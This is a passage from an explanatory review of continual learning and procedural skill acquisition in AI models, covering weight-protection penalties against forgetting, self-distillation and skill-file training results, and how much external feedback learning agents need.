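*L*(*w*) = *L*_new(*w*) + (*λ*/2) Σ *F*_*i*(*w*_*i* − *v*_*i*)^2

*L*_new is the error on the new task, and *v*_*i* is the value of weight *i* after training on the old task. *F*_*i* estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and *λ* controls how strongly the formula protects old abilities. The network can't learn the new task if *λ* is too high, and it forgets the old one if *λ* is too low. In 2025 Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal found that reinforcement learning on a new task caused less forgetting than imitating supplied answers, because it kept the model closer to its original behaviour.

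These methods reduce forgetting, but learning during everyday use remains difficult. SEAL gradually lost accuracy on earlier passages as it trained on new ones. A newer method, Retrospective Self-Distillation, fine-tunes a model on its own runs over several rounds. It reportedly raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on household tasks in unfamiliar rooms from 62.9 to 76.6 per cent, a gain of 13.7 points. Zep's skills produced some larger gains and some smaller ones without changing any weights. The starting scores and test software differed, so the results do not show which method is better.

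Training can also improve a model's general ability to carry out procedures. In *Skill2Env* (2026), fine-tuning on practice tasks built from skill files raised a model's SkillsBench score by 14.3 points with automatic skill loading and by 10.4 without it. The model could still open the files when they weren't loaded automatically, so the 10.4-point gain does not show that it had learned the procedures themselves.

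A model's weights are a poor place to store procedures that change often. Badhe and colleagues point out that software and company rules can change faster than a firm can retrain its model. Leung, Shen and Ye note in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) that people seem to turn memories of events into general procedures partly by replaying them offline, and that language models have no clear equivalent. A system could imitate this by keeping new procedures in files and training the model on them once it had enough varied cases, while still training it on the old ones.

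### How much help a learner needs

Most of the successful systems had help acquiring their routines, although some people argue that a general intelligence must acquire them unaided. García-Carrasco and colleagues sorted their traces into families and specified how other software would call the finished programs. Zep's cheaper models learned from a stronger model, whose work was scored on the benchmarks. In the Eight Puzzle, a person suggested moves to Soar. Tao's agent came closest to learning alone, since it diagnosed its own failures and improved its own method for revising skills, but it still needed tests that someone else had written.

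People don't meet a strict version of this requirement either. Anderson's geometry student had a textbook, and a doctor who never hears what happened to their patients can practise for years without learning which diagnoses were wrong. The experiments do support a need for feedback that doesn't come from the learner's own opinion. It doesn't have to come from a person, since a robot can see that a plate has broken and a programmer's agent can run the code.

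Researchers have tested whether agents can recognise which tasks recur much less than whether they can write procedures for them, because most experiments group the tasks or supply the relevant skill in advance. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes early attempts to train agents to decide what to keep from their experience. An agent that could do this reliably would no longer need a person to tell it which routines to learn, but it would still need to check whether they worked.
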